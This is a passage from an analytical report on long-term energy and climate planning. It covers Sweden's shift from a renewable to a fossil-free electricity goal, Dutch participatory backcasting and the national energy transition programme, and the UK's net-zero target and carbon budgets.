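Owners then closed four more reactors by the end of 2020. *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes premature closures as late as 2020 to the old phase-out policy. This explanation is not very convincing, because owners made those decisions years after the repeal, when electricity was cheap. *Sweden energy commission files final report*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE, notes that the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing party, blamed the low prices on subsidies for renewable power.

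Six of the 12 reactors covered by the referendum remain: three at Forsmark, two at Ringhals and one at Oskarshamn. Oskarshamn's owners are considering running its reactor for 80 years. The 2010 date assumed a 25-year lifetime, which now looks far too short.

### From renewable to fossil-free

In 2016 the government and three opposition parties agreed on a new goal, which EurObserv'ER's *Renewable energy policy factsheet* (2020) gives as 100 per cent renewable electricity production by 2040. The agreement did not require any reactor to close by then. The Swedish Energy Agency began to work out what a fully renewable system might look like. pv magazine's *Swedish energy agency eyes PV to achieve 100% renewables by 2040* (2019) describes five scenarios in which Sweden would generate about 160 TWh in 2045. Hydropower would supply 70 TWh in each, while the shares of wind, solar and combined heat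 and power would vary.

In June 2023, a new government changed the wording of the goal from "renewable" to "fossil-free", which allows nuclear power to count towards it. Nuclear power supplied 50 of the 172 TWh that Sweden generated in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association. Hydropower supplied 65 TWh, wind 40, biofuels and waste 11, solar 4, and fossil fuels less than 1.

| Criterion | Sweden in 2024 |
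|---|---|
| Renewable share of generation | 70 per cent |
| Renewable generation compared with domestic electricity use | 87 per cent |
| Fossil-free share of generation | more than 99 per cent |

The middle figure is higher than the first because Sweden exports a lot of electricity. To meet the old goal, the country had to replace nearly a third of its generation within 16 years, but it had already practically met the new one.

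Whether this change was a correction or an evasion depends on why people had wanted renewable electricity. If they wanted to protect the climate, "fossil-free" is the better criterion because it rules out the fuels that drive climate change. If they wanted to avoid nuclear waste, accidents or dependence on experts, the government had abandoned their goal.

Ekberg and Hultman found that Palme's office was already using carbon dioxide as an argument for nuclear power against the Centre Party in February 1975, although the same government went on investing in oil exploration. *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy* is therefore not quite right to call the fall in Sweden's emissions after 1972 a by-product on the grounds that climate was not yet part of political debate. Climate was one argument among several at the time and has since become the main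 test.

Planners cannot work backward from a goal that a country has already met. The fossil-free goal is difficult because of the expected growth in demand, which is not part of the goal. NEA's *A Least-Cost Capacity Mix to Satisfy Growing Electricity Demand Without Carbon Emissions* (2026), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, has both conditions in its title. In November 2023 the government announced plans for two large new reactors, but construction had not begun on any reactor by October 2026, according to World Nuclear Association's *Sweden*.

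The old disagreement continues under the new goal. Open Access Government's *Research to reduce polarisation in the Swedish energy policy debate* (2023) describes a debate still divided between nuclear power and wind. AirClim's *2040 vision for the Swedish energy system* (2025) is a kind of successor to Solar Sweden, with no fossil fuels, nuclear power or carbon capture. It halves the country's energy supply between 2017 and 2040, partly because the statistics no longer include waste heat from the closed reactors. Landscape also remains a difficulty. *Projected wind energy on forest land* finds that the wind farms projected for the renewable goal would take up working forests and some woodland of high conservation value.

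### Neither picture came true

Sweden in the 2020s does not look much like either end state. Nuclear power produces less than the 58 TWh expected from 12 reactors in 1980, and the breeder reactors were never built. Bengt Johansson's *Energy Governance in Sweden* reports that renewables now provide more than half of the energy Swedes use, which is closer to Solar Sweden. But his *Biomass in Sweden* traces the growth in biomass to the forest industry, district heating and a 1991 tax reform, not to plantations. Biomass supplied 110 TWh in 2004, compared with the 280 TWh that the 1970s researchers hoped to get from plantations alone.

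The researchers designed both futures to free a growing economy from imported oil. Sweden has gone a long way towards that aim with a mixture of the two. Its use of oil products fell from 350 TWh in 1970 to 205 TWh in 2004, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2013 that homes and power stations no longer used oil, though transport still did. These results cannot show which future was the better choice, because both had the same aim.

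The two futures differed mainly in how close people would be to their energy supply, which none of Sweden's later targets measured. Cities and industrial firms once owned much of the country's generation, but many sold their plants in the 1990s, and by 2006 three large companies dominated the market. Solar panels are an exception. IEA PVPS, the IEA's solar power programme, classes about 92 per cent of installations as distributed, but solar panels produce only 2.4 per cent of Sweden's electricity. Sweden obtained many of Solar Sweden's energy sources without the local control its designers expected them to bring.

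## Dutch backcasting projects and the national energy transition programme

Researchers designed the Solar Sweden and Nuclear Sweden futures themselves and left the choice between them to politicians. In the 1990s, Dutch researchers tried participatory backcasting instead, involving companies, ministries and campaign groups while they were still developing a vision. They hoped that people who helped make a vision would then carry it out. In 2007, Quist tested this hope by tracing what had become of three projects on food and land use five to ten years after they ended, a longer period than earlier evaluations had covered.

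The Dutch government used similar ideas on a much larger scale in a national energy transition programme from 2001 to about 2010. The programme attracted far more criticism than the food projects, mostly about who had been allowed to choose the vision.

### Three projects on food and land use

Two of the three projects belonged to the government's Sustainable Technology Development programme. One looked for protein foods that could replace meat, and the other tried to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management in the rural region of Winterswijk. The third was about how households shop, cook and eat, and was part of an international research project that ran from 1998 to 2000.

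Quist carried out about 30 interviews, mostly in 2004 and 2005, and searched project reports and other documents. For each project he recorded the activities that followed it, the people and organisations behind them, and the money they had raised. He then used the three cases to check 14 propositions about what makes follow-up more likely.

He had worked on the protein foods project from 1994 and conducted the household project, and one of his supervisors had helped write the original proposal for the government programme. This gave him detailed knowledge of the cases, but also a reason to judge them favourably. To his credit, his harshest verdict is on the household project.

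He also drew up a general method for participatory backcasting, based on four existing approaches. It has five steps:

1. Study the problem, and agree on the goals and assumptions.
2. Develop a vision of the future.
3. Look back from the vision to find out what would have to change.
4. Work out the vision in more detail and write an agenda for follow-up.
5. Get organisations to adopt the results and act on them.

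Quist found all five steps in each project, though the organisers often reordered or repeated them. The steps can't explain why some projects were more successful than others, because the least successful project included them too.

### A twentyfold improvement by 2040

The government programme required every project to aim for a "factor 20" improvement by 2040, which meant meeting people's needs with a twentieth of the environmental damage. Senior people at the ministries and in some leading industries had approved this goal before the projects began.

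Officials calculated the number by assuming that over 50 years the world's population would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and its wealth by a factor of 4 to 8, while total environmental damage would have to stay level or fall by half. The lowest assumptions give 1.5 × 4 = 6 and the highest give 2 × 8 × 2 = 32, though Quist gives the range as 10 to 30.

This calculation may count population growth twice. Quist equates the growth in wealth with growth in global GDP of 2.5 to 4.5 per cent a year, which already includes the effect of population growth. If the officials meant GDP, the necessary improvement would be a factor of between 4 and 16. Participants in the later projects had little occasion to question the calculation, because factor 20 was a condition of the work.

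### Replacing 40 per cent of Dutch meat

The protein foods project started in 1992 as an idea for growing meat from animal cells. A feasibility study led the organisers to drop this idea because the technology was at an early stage and seemed unlikely to achieve factor 20. They turned to plants, moulds and single-celled organisms. Three ministries, the food company Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist-brocades paid for the main project.

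Researchers defined 18 possible foods and compared them with pork on environmental damage, cost and appeal to consumers. They chose seven for closer study, from sources including peas, lupins and moulds. They concluded that these foods would do 10 to 30 times less environmental damage than pork and could be produced on a large scale with more research.

The project's vision was that such foods would replace 40 per cent of the meat eaten in the Netherlands by 2035. The first milestone was 5 per cent by 2005.

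The 40 per cent figure was really a forecast. Experts extrapolated existing trends and expected processed meat, such as sausages, mince and the meat in ready meals, to grow from 45 to 75 per cent of all meat. The researchers thought that if the new foods were as good as meat, they could take half of this market, but none of the market for steaks. Half of 75 per cent is 37.5 per cent, or "nearly 40%". They also assumed the government would give no exceptional support.

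A backcast is supposed to start from what people want. Here, the desired reduction in environmental damage came from the government programme, and the desired market share came from an estimate of what consumers would accept. The estimate made the vision more believable to food companies, but it also meant that nobody asked how much meat the Dutch ought to eat in 2035, or what a government willing to intervene could achieve.

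Many participants doubted the 40 per cent goal but strongly supported the 5 per cent milestone, which they thought would be easy to reach. However, meat alternatives still had a share of less than 5 per cent in the mid-2000s, although consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The project had closed in 1996, so nobody had the job of responding to the missed milestone. The main follow-up research programme dropped the 40 per cent goal.

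The vision was not absurd, since growth of about 7 per cent a year would raise the share from 5 to 40 per cent in 30 years. But according to Wageningen Economic Research, Dutch meat consumption stayed at roughly 75 to 80 kilograms of carcass weight a person from 2005 into the early 2020s. With nine years left, the country is far from replacing 40 per cent of its meat.

The government now aims for half of the protein in Dutch diets to come from plants by 2030. The national food consumption survey for 2019 to 2021 put the share at 43 per cent. This goal uses a different measure from the project's vision, which makes it sound much closer to success. It counts the protein in bread and other ordinary plant foods, and people can raise the share by eating less cheese.

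### What the projects led to

The largest direct result of the protein foods project was Profetas, a research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004. It had 15 research projects, involved nearly 50 people and cost about 3 million guilders (roughly €1.4 million). It concentrated on one crop, the green pea, to keep the work manageable. This suited the scientists better than the companies. Unilever, for example, had much more experience with soya, and no major international supplier of pea protein took part.

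Three of the five companies left before the end. One was Boekos, a meat producer that was also the main Dutch supplier of meat alternatives and had been among the most enthusiastic participants. Another meat company bought it in 2001 and closed all its non-meat operations. DSM, which had taken over Gist-brocades, developed an ingredient from mould protein but postponed its launch in 2004 because a supermarket price war had made meat extremely cheap.

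The dairy company Campina launched a meat alternative called Valess in 2005 and spent €3 million marketing it. Quist lists this among the effects of the project. But an independent cook had invented the product and sold Campina the patent. Campina had attended one of the project's early meetings, but Quist could not confirm any connection between that meeting and Valess. Some of the follow-up he found would probably have happened anyway.

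The land-use project led to a larger programme in Winterswijk, which involved 50 to 100 organisations and individuals and had a budget of €5–10 million. Farmers tested fields that served several purposes, and one estate filtered water by natural means. The regional development plan adopted some of the project's principles, and other regions used the same approach to develop their own visions. The region had no control over EU farming policy, which often conflicted with the idea.

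The household project led to almost nothing. Its participants wrote several proposals for further work and applied for public money. When the applications failed, the groups behind them broke up.

Even the two successes had produced only small-scale experiments and products, which Quist calls niche activities, and had left the main system as it was. He thought these might be first steps towards larger changes over 30 or 40 years, but saw no sign that such changes were imminent. The meat industry's reaction supports this view. Its representatives hardly resisted the vision of the protein foods project, and the chair of the national meat board described meat alternatives as a niche market that the industry could also serve.

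### What helped

The two successful projects had a good deal in common that the household project lacked.

| | Protein foods | Land use | Household nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | about €2 million | about €2 million | about €200,000 |
| People involved | 100 to 150 | 100 to 150 | 40 to 50 |
| Visions | one | one | three |
| Champions | two | two | none |
| Backing from senior management | yes | yes | no |
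| Participants who contributed money | yes | yes | no |
| Influence of most participants on content | low to moderate | low to moderate | high |
| Later activity | substantial | substantial | very little |

A champion is someone who promotes the vision among people who can act on it. The protein foods project had two: its manager, Hans Linsen, who knew the food industry, and Leo Jansen, who chaired the government programme and knew the research councils. When the main Dutch research council was looking for an environmental topic in 1995, Jansen was in the small group that suggested building on the programme, which eventually led to Profetas.

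Quist also found that a single vision helped, as did support from senior people in ministries and companies. Participants who contributed money or staff were more likely to continue than those who only attended workshops. It also mattered whether participants changed their minds together. Individuals learned a lot in all three projects, but only the two successful ones led groups of participants to agree on a new view of the problem.

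These factors are all plausible, but three cases are far too few to separate them. The household project lacked almost all of them and had a tenth of the money. Quist treats a sufficient budget as a necessary condition and leaves it off his list of factors, although it could explain much of the difference. Cause and effect are also hard to distinguish. A company that pays to take part in a project probably already sees some prospect of profit, and might have developed products anyway. Quist accepts that he cannot rank the factors or say how they depend on one another.

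His evidence about public money is stronger. Government budgets and research councils paid for most of the follow-up in both successful cases, including much of the work inside companies. This dependence made the visions vulnerable to policy changes. The Ministry of Agriculture had contributed 400,000 guilders to Profetas but later decided to leave meat alternatives to the market, partly because the meat industry was important to the economy.

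### How little influence participants needed

Theories of participation generally suggest that people support a decision more if they had more control over it. Quist therefore expected more follow-up where participants had more influence, both on the content of the vision and on how the organisers ran the project. His cases gave little support to either expectation. The organisers kept control of the process in all three projects, yet two of the projects still had substantial follow-up. The household project had the least follow-up, although its participants had the most say over the content.

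The study shows that a project can have considerable follow-up without giving participants control of the process. It can't show that control would have made no difference, because none of the projects offered it. The household project's failure is also weak evidence against giving participants influence over content, because the project had so many other disadvantages.

In the protein foods project, influence depended heavily on when people joined. Six early interviews and a meeting with technical experts and research directors largely settled its direction. Consumer and environmental groups took part later, in three meetings of a day and a half each. Some wanted to discuss eating less meat, or objected to the focus on business and technology, but the project's objectives were already fixed and could not accommodate these alternatives. The organisers made limited use of the comments because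 they were more concerned with winning commitment. The companies paying for the project could also speak to the project manager privately.

The narrow agenda probably made the project quicker and more attractive to business, but it also meant treating environmental groups' ideas as a distraction. Those groups had favoured eating less meat and choosing organic meat. A decade later, in 2006, the Profetas researchers said that Dutch consumers should ideally eat a third less protein, get another third from plants, and get the rest from meat produced by less intensive farming. Two of these three recommendations were close to what the environmental groups had wanted.

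People want participation partly because it makes a plan more likely to succeed, and partly because those the plan affects have a right to be heard. A project can serve the first purpose well and the second badly. Quist suggested that organisers decide in advance which purpose they are pursuing, since each may require different participants.

### Backcasts that do not say who must act

The protein foods project ended with an agenda of seven groups of activities. Most were uncontroversial, such as consumer research, product development and public information. The last was regulation to expand the new industry and shrink the meat industry. The agenda, as Quist reproduces it, does not assign any of the seven to a particular organisation. Companies and universities took up the research and product development because these suited them. Shrinking the meat industry was a task for the government,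 and in 2006 the Minister of Agriculture told Parliament that the state could not dictate a change in protein consumption.

This omission is typical. Josefin Wangel, co-author of the design study based on the Stockholm scenarios, reviewed backcasting studies for sustainable development in 2011 and found that they mostly described physical and technical changes. They were much less clear about how those changes would come about, and rarely specified who would have to make them. Leaving out institutions also tends to mean assuming, without saying so, that they will stay as they are, which is odd because backcasting was designed for problems that existing institutions have failed to solve.

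Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, reviewed 118 publications on backcasting and on prefiguration, in which a group, such as an eco-village, tries to live now by the rules it wants for the future. They still consider the role of the people who bring about change an open question for backcasters, and think prefiguration could help close the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Prefiguration answers the question of who must act, since the group's members start with themselves, but it is less obvious how it would help with steps that only a government or a large company can take.

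Van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*, compared ten projects in Africa, Europe and North America that had used backcasting or similar methods to plan for climate change. They assessed how each project was set up, how it worked, what it produced and what effect it had. Their recommendations include more participation by marginal groups and more help for decision-makers in using the results. So fairness and practical effect were still weak points 16 years after the study of the three Dutch projects.

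They also recommended plans that let people switch from one pathway to another. *Backcasting for transformative water management* (van der Voorn, 2023) illustrates why with the example of a sea wall. The wall may protect a coast at first, but more families then move in behind it, so the damage is greater if the sea eventually comes over the top. A planner who treats the wall as a completed milestone could miss the point at which it becomes a danger. Someone has to keep watching after each step and have the authority to change course.

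### The energy transition programme

By the early 2000s, the Dutch environment ministry was losing interest in sustainable food. Quist reports that the ministry's new priorities included transition management, an approach to steering very long-term changes in systems such as energy and transport. Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and their colleagues had developed the approach for the government, which adopted it in the national environmental plan of 2001.

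Transition management begins with a fairly small group of "frontrunners", people whom the organisers regard as innovative and open to radical change. They agree on a long-term vision and work out several routes to it, known as transition paths. They then run small experiments along these paths and use the results to revise both the paths and the vision. Participatory backcasting is similar in many ways, and also relies on visions that people create deliberately. Quist saw one major difference. He did not assume that the government would manage the process centrally, and expected a good vision to coordinate people who were working separately.

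The Ministry of Economic Affairs took charge of the energy transition. It was responsible for energy policy and had long worked closely with the gas and electricity industries. It set up "platforms" on which people from companies, research institutes, government and a few campaign groups developed visions for different parts of the energy system. The seven eventual platforms covered biomass, gas, electricity, transport, industrial efficiency, buildings and greenhouse farming. Together they produced about 30 transition paths.

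Some of the visions were much easier to check than others. The biomass platform had a measurable target of replacing 30 per cent of fossil raw materials with plant material by 2030. The gas platform wanted the Netherlands to become the cleanest and most innovative gas country in the world. It is hard to tell when a country has achieved this, and the vision assumes that there will still be a gas industry.

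In 2005, the government appointed a task force to give the programme more direction. Its chair was the head of Shell in the Netherlands.

The programme had little influence on the rest of energy policy. In 2006, the same ministry closed its main subsidy for renewable electricity to new applicants. Energy companies also went ahead with three large new coal-fired power stations while the platforms were discussing a sustainable electricity supply. The coalition that took office in October 2010 ended the programme and replaced it with support for "top sectors" of the economy, including energy. Renewable sources provided about 4 per cent of the energy the country used that year.

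Nine years is too short to judge a plan for several decades, but the way the programme ended shows that a new government could drop the visions with almost no political backlash, because no law required anyone to pursue them and few voters knew they existed.

### The argument over who sets the vision

In a study published in 2008 and based on interviews and policy documents, the political scientist Carolyn Hendriks found that experts, officials and established businesses dominated the programme's networks, and that the organisers had made little effort to involve the wider public. Many participants judged the networks by their results and gave little thought to whether the networks represented the people the transition would affect. She called this a "democratic disconnect".

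Florian Kern and Adrian Smith, who specialise in energy and innovation policy, reached a related conclusion in the same year. They were concerned more with the effect on the transition itself than with the rights of those left out. They examined the programme's documents, interviewed participants and looked at who held positions on the platforms and the task force. They thought the established energy companies were strong enough to capture the programme. It was supposed to restructure the energy system, but these companies had good reason to prefer changes that preserved their place in it.

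Their evidence shows that the companies had the opportunity to weaken the programme's ambitions. It is harder to show what the visions would have been without the companies. The gas platform's vision fits the charge well. The biomass target fits it less clearly, since replacing nearly a third of fossil raw materials would have been a large change, although power companies could profit from burning biomass in their coal plants.

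Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker had made a more basic objection in a 2007 theoretical essay, which did not depend on how the Dutch had carried out their programme. They argued that talk of managing a transition suggests a neutral manager outside the system, when in fact someone has to decide what the system is, what is wrong with it and what would count as an improvement, and each of these decisions favours some people over others. They also thought that transition management focused too much on technology and too little on everyday habits, which can change energy use greatly without anyone planning it.

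Rotmans and Kemp replied to Shove and Walker in 2008, denying that transition management was an attempt to control society from above. In their view, nobody can command a transition, but people can influence its speed and direction. Transition management's visions are provisional, several paths remain open at once, and participants are supposed to revise their goals as they learn. Rotmans and Kemp also argued for starting with frontrunners, because a group that represented every existing interest would probably defend the existing system.

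The reply is convincing as a defence of the theory, because it matters less who wrote the first version of a vision if the vision really is open to revision. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about who revises it, since the same selected group decides what it has learned from an experiment and whether the goal should change. The reply also fits the actual programme poorly, because the head of a large oil company's national branch, however imaginative, is an unusual choice of frontrunner for a transition away from fossil fuels.

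James Meadowcroft, a political scientist, broadened the argument in 2009. He expected changes in energy systems to be messy and full of conflict, because governments, companies and voters disagree about the goal as well as how to reach it. Some people, for instance, see nuclear power or capturing carbon dioxide from coal plants as part of a sustainable future, while others want to get rid of them. A small group can avoid this disagreement by choosing its members carefully, but will face it once the group needs a law or a large amount of public money. His argument was about energy politics in general and did not rest on a detailed study of the platforms, but the way the Dutch programme ended a year later is at least consistent with it.

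### Effective follow-up and fair participation

The critics of the energy transition programme objected to much of what Quist had found helpful. He recommended backing from senior managers, participants who bring money, and a few key people who strongly influence the content. The programme had something like all three. An organiser who wants quick results has good reason to choose such people, but they are seldom typical of the people those results will affect.

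How much harm this does depends partly on what the chosen participants stand to lose. Unilever and Gist-brocades could help plan a future with less meat because neither depended on selling it. Shell and the gas companies were planning the future of their own main business. Boekos was in between, since it sold mostly meat but saw a chance to profit from the alternatives. Its support was real until a company with no such interest bought it. An organiser could therefore ask whether each powerful participant would survive the end state, and give those that would not less influence over the vision. They would still have to help plan the steps, since they own most of the equipment that has to change.

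Quist mentions another solution, from urban planning, which is to bring in those with resources at the design stage and the public later. The protein foods project shows the weakness of this order, because by the time the consumer and environmental groups joined, they could only discuss how to make the chosen future acceptable.

The reverse order seems more promising. The public, or the politicians it elects, would choose the end state, and smaller groups with money and expertise would then work out how to reach it. This would be slower, and companies might be less eager to pay for a future they had not helped to choose. But a goal with wide public support would be harder for the next government to drop.

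## The United Kingdom's 2050 target and its carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 made the United Kingdom's long-term emissions target a legal duty, whereas the Dutch government could end its energy transition programme in 2010 without breaking any law. The Act commits the government to a level of emissions in 2050 and to a series of five-year limits before then, called carbon budgets. The 2050 target has risen from a 60 per cent cut to 80 per cent and then to net zero.

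### How 60 per cent became net zero

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the government, proposed the first figure in June 2000, a cut in carbon dioxide emissions to 60 per cent below their 1997 level by about 2050. The Inter-departmental Analysts Group's *Long-term Reductions in Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the UK* (2002), written by government officials, explains how the Commission derived it. The Commission started from a ceiling of 550 parts per million (ppm) on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, about double the level before industrialisation. It then divided the emissions allowed under this ceiling among countries by a rule called contraction and convergence, under which the world total shrinks while national shares move towards an equal amount per person, in this case by 2050.

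Scientists can estimate how much the world can emit before the concentration reaches 550 ppm, and roughly how much warming would follow, but they cannot determine how much warming people should accept. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, objected at the time that 550 ppm was not entirely safe, since even 450 ppm would bring warming and higher seas. The sharing rule is a moral principle, not a scientific finding. It entitles citizens of every nation, rich or poor, to emit the same amount, according to the Commission's news release, which the campaign group NIRS reproduces.

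The officials calculated that the same ceiling and rule required a cut of about 80 per cent from the United States and 53 per cent from the European Union. An earlier date for convergence would have meant faster cuts for rich countries, and a rule that counted past emissions would have required larger cuts from Britain, which industrialised first. The government had not agreed to contraction and convergence in 2002, and it adopted the 60 per cent goal in 2003 without committing to the rule. Because ministers did not endorse the method used to derive the goal, it was unclear how the goal should change if the science changed.

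By the time the government proposed to put the 60 per cent target into law, many people thought it too weak. *2050 Vision*, from the London think tank IPPR, argued that countries like the UK needed to cut carbon dioxide by at least 80 per cent to avoid 2°C of warming. While the bill was before Parliament, a new official adviser, now called the Climate Change Committee, recommended an 80 per cent cut covering all greenhouse gases. It wanted to keep expected warming close to 2°C and make 4°C very unlikely. It calculated that world emissions would have to halve by 2050, to a little over two tonnes per person, and doubted that any global deal would let rich countries emit much more than that per person. The Royal Commission had also arrived at roughly equal shares per person, but it had argued from fairness, while the Committee relied partly on what other countries would accept.

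A Conservative government changed the target to net zero in 2019. The scientific basis, as Evans (2026) explains in *Q&A* for the website Carbon Brief, is that warming stops getting worse only when net emissions reach zero, and the world would have to get there by 2050 to have a chance of staying within 1.5°C. The net-zero target made the end state simpler, because a world at net zero has no remaining allowance to divide between countries. Fairness now mainly affects how early each country gets there and how much it emits in the meantime. The Committee thought a rich country with a long history of emissions should not be slower than the world as a whole. The target also became stricter partly because the technology had become cheaper, and the Committee expected net zero to cost 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in 2050, no more than Parliament had accepted for the 80 per cent target.

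### Why the total matters more than the end year

Between 2000 and 2005, researchers at the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research network, backcast from the 60 per cent target. In *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I*, Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008) point out that the Royal Commission had used the national emissions inventory, which omits international aviation and shipping because countries have no agreed way to divide those emissions. A 60 per cent cut in the emissions it counts therefore did not correspond to 550 ppm. Government analysts expected international aviation alone to add 14 to 21 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2050, when the target would leave about 62 million for everything else.

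The Tyndall team included both sectors and drafted eight scenarios for the energy system in 2050. Twenty invited experts reviewed them, and the team kept four. All four met the target, though their annual energy use ranged from the equivalent of 90 million tonnes of oil to 330 million, compared with about 170 million at the time. The lowest relied on public transport and less demand, and the highest on a large expansion of nuclear power. One of the middle two included more airport runways.

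At a second workshop, people from organisations responsible for energy policy worked out what each future would need by 2015 and 2030, and which policies might achieve it. They had no say in the 60 per cent goal. The one-day workshop was also too short, so the researchers had to complete many of the pathways themselves.

Two earlier British backcasts had described 2050 but not the whole transition. The Tyndall team included 2015 and 2030, which let it track cumulative emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so warming depends mainly on the total emitted, which is also why scientists can calculate a global carbon budget. A target for 2050 alone does not limit total emissions. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units a year in 2000 and must reach 40 by 2050. One starts cutting at once, by the same amount every year, while the other waits until 2030 and then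 cuts steadily. Both meet the target, but over the 50 years the first emits about 3,500 units and the second about 4,400.

| | Emissions in 2000 | In 2030 | In 2050 | Total over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts from 2000 | 100 | 64 | 40 | 3,500 |
| Cuts from 2030 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 4,400 |

Both countries meet the target, but the second emits 900 units more, equal to nine years of emissions at the starting rate. To match the first country's total, the second would have only 500 units left for the last 20 years, or 25 a year. Its emissions would have to fall below its 2050 target almost immediately.

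Kevin Anderson and Alice Bows of the Tyndall team later argued that governments should derive their targets from cumulative emissions. Carbon budgets partly follow this approach, since each limits total emissions over five years. But the Act sets no limit for the whole period to 2050, so cumulative emissions depend on the path successive governments choose.

### How the Act assigns the steps

The House of Commons passed the Act by 463 votes to five. It requires the government to set each carbon budget about 12 years before the budget period starts. This gives companies time to plan, but the ministers who set a budget will probably have left office long before anyone knows whether the country has met it.

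The government must first take advice from the Climate Change Committee. Ministers may set the budget higher or lower than the Committee recommends, but they must explain why, according to *Analysis* by ECIU, a think tank that supports net zero. So far none has departed from the advice. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the budget. After that, the responsible minister must prepare policies that he or she believes will enable the country to meet it, according to the government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan*. The Committee reports to Parliament on progress every year. If emissions exceed a budget, the minister must propose how to make up the excess in later periods.

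Wangel found that backcasts rarely specify who has to act. The Climate Change Act is unusually clear that the government must, but it places no duty on the people who buy boilers and cars. To influence what they buy, ministers need subsidies and other laws, such as the mandate that requires car makers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles.

Courts can review whether ministers have met their obligations. Evans reports that groups including Friends of the Earth and ClientEarth won High Court cases against two plans by Conservative governments. In 2022 the judge found that the minister had not known enough about what individual policies would contribute. In 2024 another judge found that the minister had assumed, without good evidence, that every policy would work in full. The government had to write new plans, the latest in October 2025. The judges considered whether the minister had adequate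 grounds for believing that the plan would work, and did not choose policies or order anyone to cut emissions. Few other backcasts have had to meet that standard.

Parliament votes on a budget before it sees the final plan. As prime minister, Rishi Sunak proposed reversing this order, and Carbon Brief reports that the Committee supports publishing a draft plan before the vote. Backcasting recommends choosing the goal first, but doing so also lets politicians support a target without having to defend the steps to reach it.

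### Emissions against the budgets

The government's *Carbon Budgets* lists the levels of all seven budgets and the results so far. Both are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

| Period | Limit | Average per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | 1 per cent below |
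| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | 14 per cent below |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | 15 per cent below |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | on track |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | |
| 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | |
| 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | |

The limit drops sharply after 2032 because the government set the sixth and seventh budgets to reach net zero, and the earlier ones to reach only an 80 per cent cut in emissions. The later budgets also include the UK's share of international aviation and shipping, which corrects the omission that the Tyndall researchers identified.

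The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) puts the United Kingdom's 2025 emissions at 407 million tonnes including aviation and shipping, half the 1990 level. Excluding aviation and shipping, they were 367 million tonnes, 11 per cent below the average that the fourth carbon budget allows for 2026 and 2027. The Committee therefore considers it highly likely that the country will meet that budget.

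Meeting the early budgets is only modest evidence that the Act works, because a recession reduced emissions during the first period and the pandemic reduced them during the third. The Committee also warns that the country must keep emissions well below the fourth and fifth budgets to reach net zero.

UK emissions fell by 290 million tonnes between 2008 and 2025, and the electricity sector accounted for almost half of the fall. The country's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024, and emissions from gas-fired generation have more than halved since 2008. The sector now produces only 7 per cent of emissions, so it cannot deliver another cut of that size.

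Industrial emissions fell by 56 per cent over the same period. This was about 50 million tonnes, or a little under a fifth of the total fall, by a rough calculation from the Committee's figures. Some of the industrial reduction came from a shift towards products that take less carbon to make, and some from lower output. The closure of the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks accounts for almost two-thirds of the reduction between 2023 and 2025. An electric furnace is due to replace them by late 2027, but several chemical and glass plants closed permanently in 2025. The Committee notes that the decline of heavy industry began before climate policy and high gas prices have recently made it worse.

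Carbon budgets cover only emissions within the country's borders. If those emissions had fallen because British factories moved abroad, the emissions from making the country's imports should have risen. They did rise until about 2008, so relocation may explain some of the earlier fall, but they have changed very little since. Relocation therefore can't explain most of the fall since the Act. However, the latest data on imports are from 2022, before Port Talbot's furnaces and the chemical plants closed. If the country replaces their output with imports, the closures will count as a cut under the budgets even though global emissions may not have fallen.

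### The Seventh Carbon Budget

The seventh budget limits emissions to 535 million tonnes from 2038 to 2042, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. The government also considered cuts of 83 and 89 per cent. It thought that 83 per cent would risk too little investment and that 89 per cent might prove undeliverable, which would damage the country's credibility. The net zero target had already narrowed the range of options, and the government chose among them on practical grounds.

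Parliament has adopted the budget. The Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93 on 24 June 2026, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). A day earlier, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to express regret about it, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Such a vote does not block an order.

The Committee derived the level from a pathway for each sector. Refindustry's *UK Parliament sets Seventh Carbon Budget at 535 MtCO2e* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of the cuts by 2040 would come from low-carbon electricity and from using it in place of fossil fuels. In the Committee's 2025 advice, about half of homes would have heat pumps by 2040, and about three-quarters of cars and vans would be electric. The dates depend partly on how long equipment lasts, as they did in the Dutch transport study. Gas boilers last about 15 years, so households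 would have to stop installing them by about 2035 for hardly any to be still running in 2050.

These steps are easy to check, and some are badly behind schedule. Fewer than 2 per cent of British homes have a heat pump. Installers fitted about 52,000 in existing homes in 2025, only 7 per cent more than the year before. The government expects around 250,000 a year by 2030, which would take growth of about 37 per cent every year. Electric cars are doing better, at nearly a quarter of new car sales. The Committee has to point out such delays every June, a job nobody had for the soft energy path. In 2026 it told Parliament that the government was not moving fast enough.

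The government and the Committee agree on the level of the budget but not fully on how to meet it. The Committee wants people to eat less meat and the number of flights to grow more slowly. The government relies much less on either change, so it needs more machinery to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Its current plan, which runs to 2037, relies on such removals for 17 per cent of the cuts after 2030, and the Committee finds that the plan lacks detail on how to achieve them. Partly because it uses more removals, the government puts the net investment cost of the seventh budget at 1.2 per cent of GDP a year, whereas the Committee's equivalent figure is 0.2 per cent.

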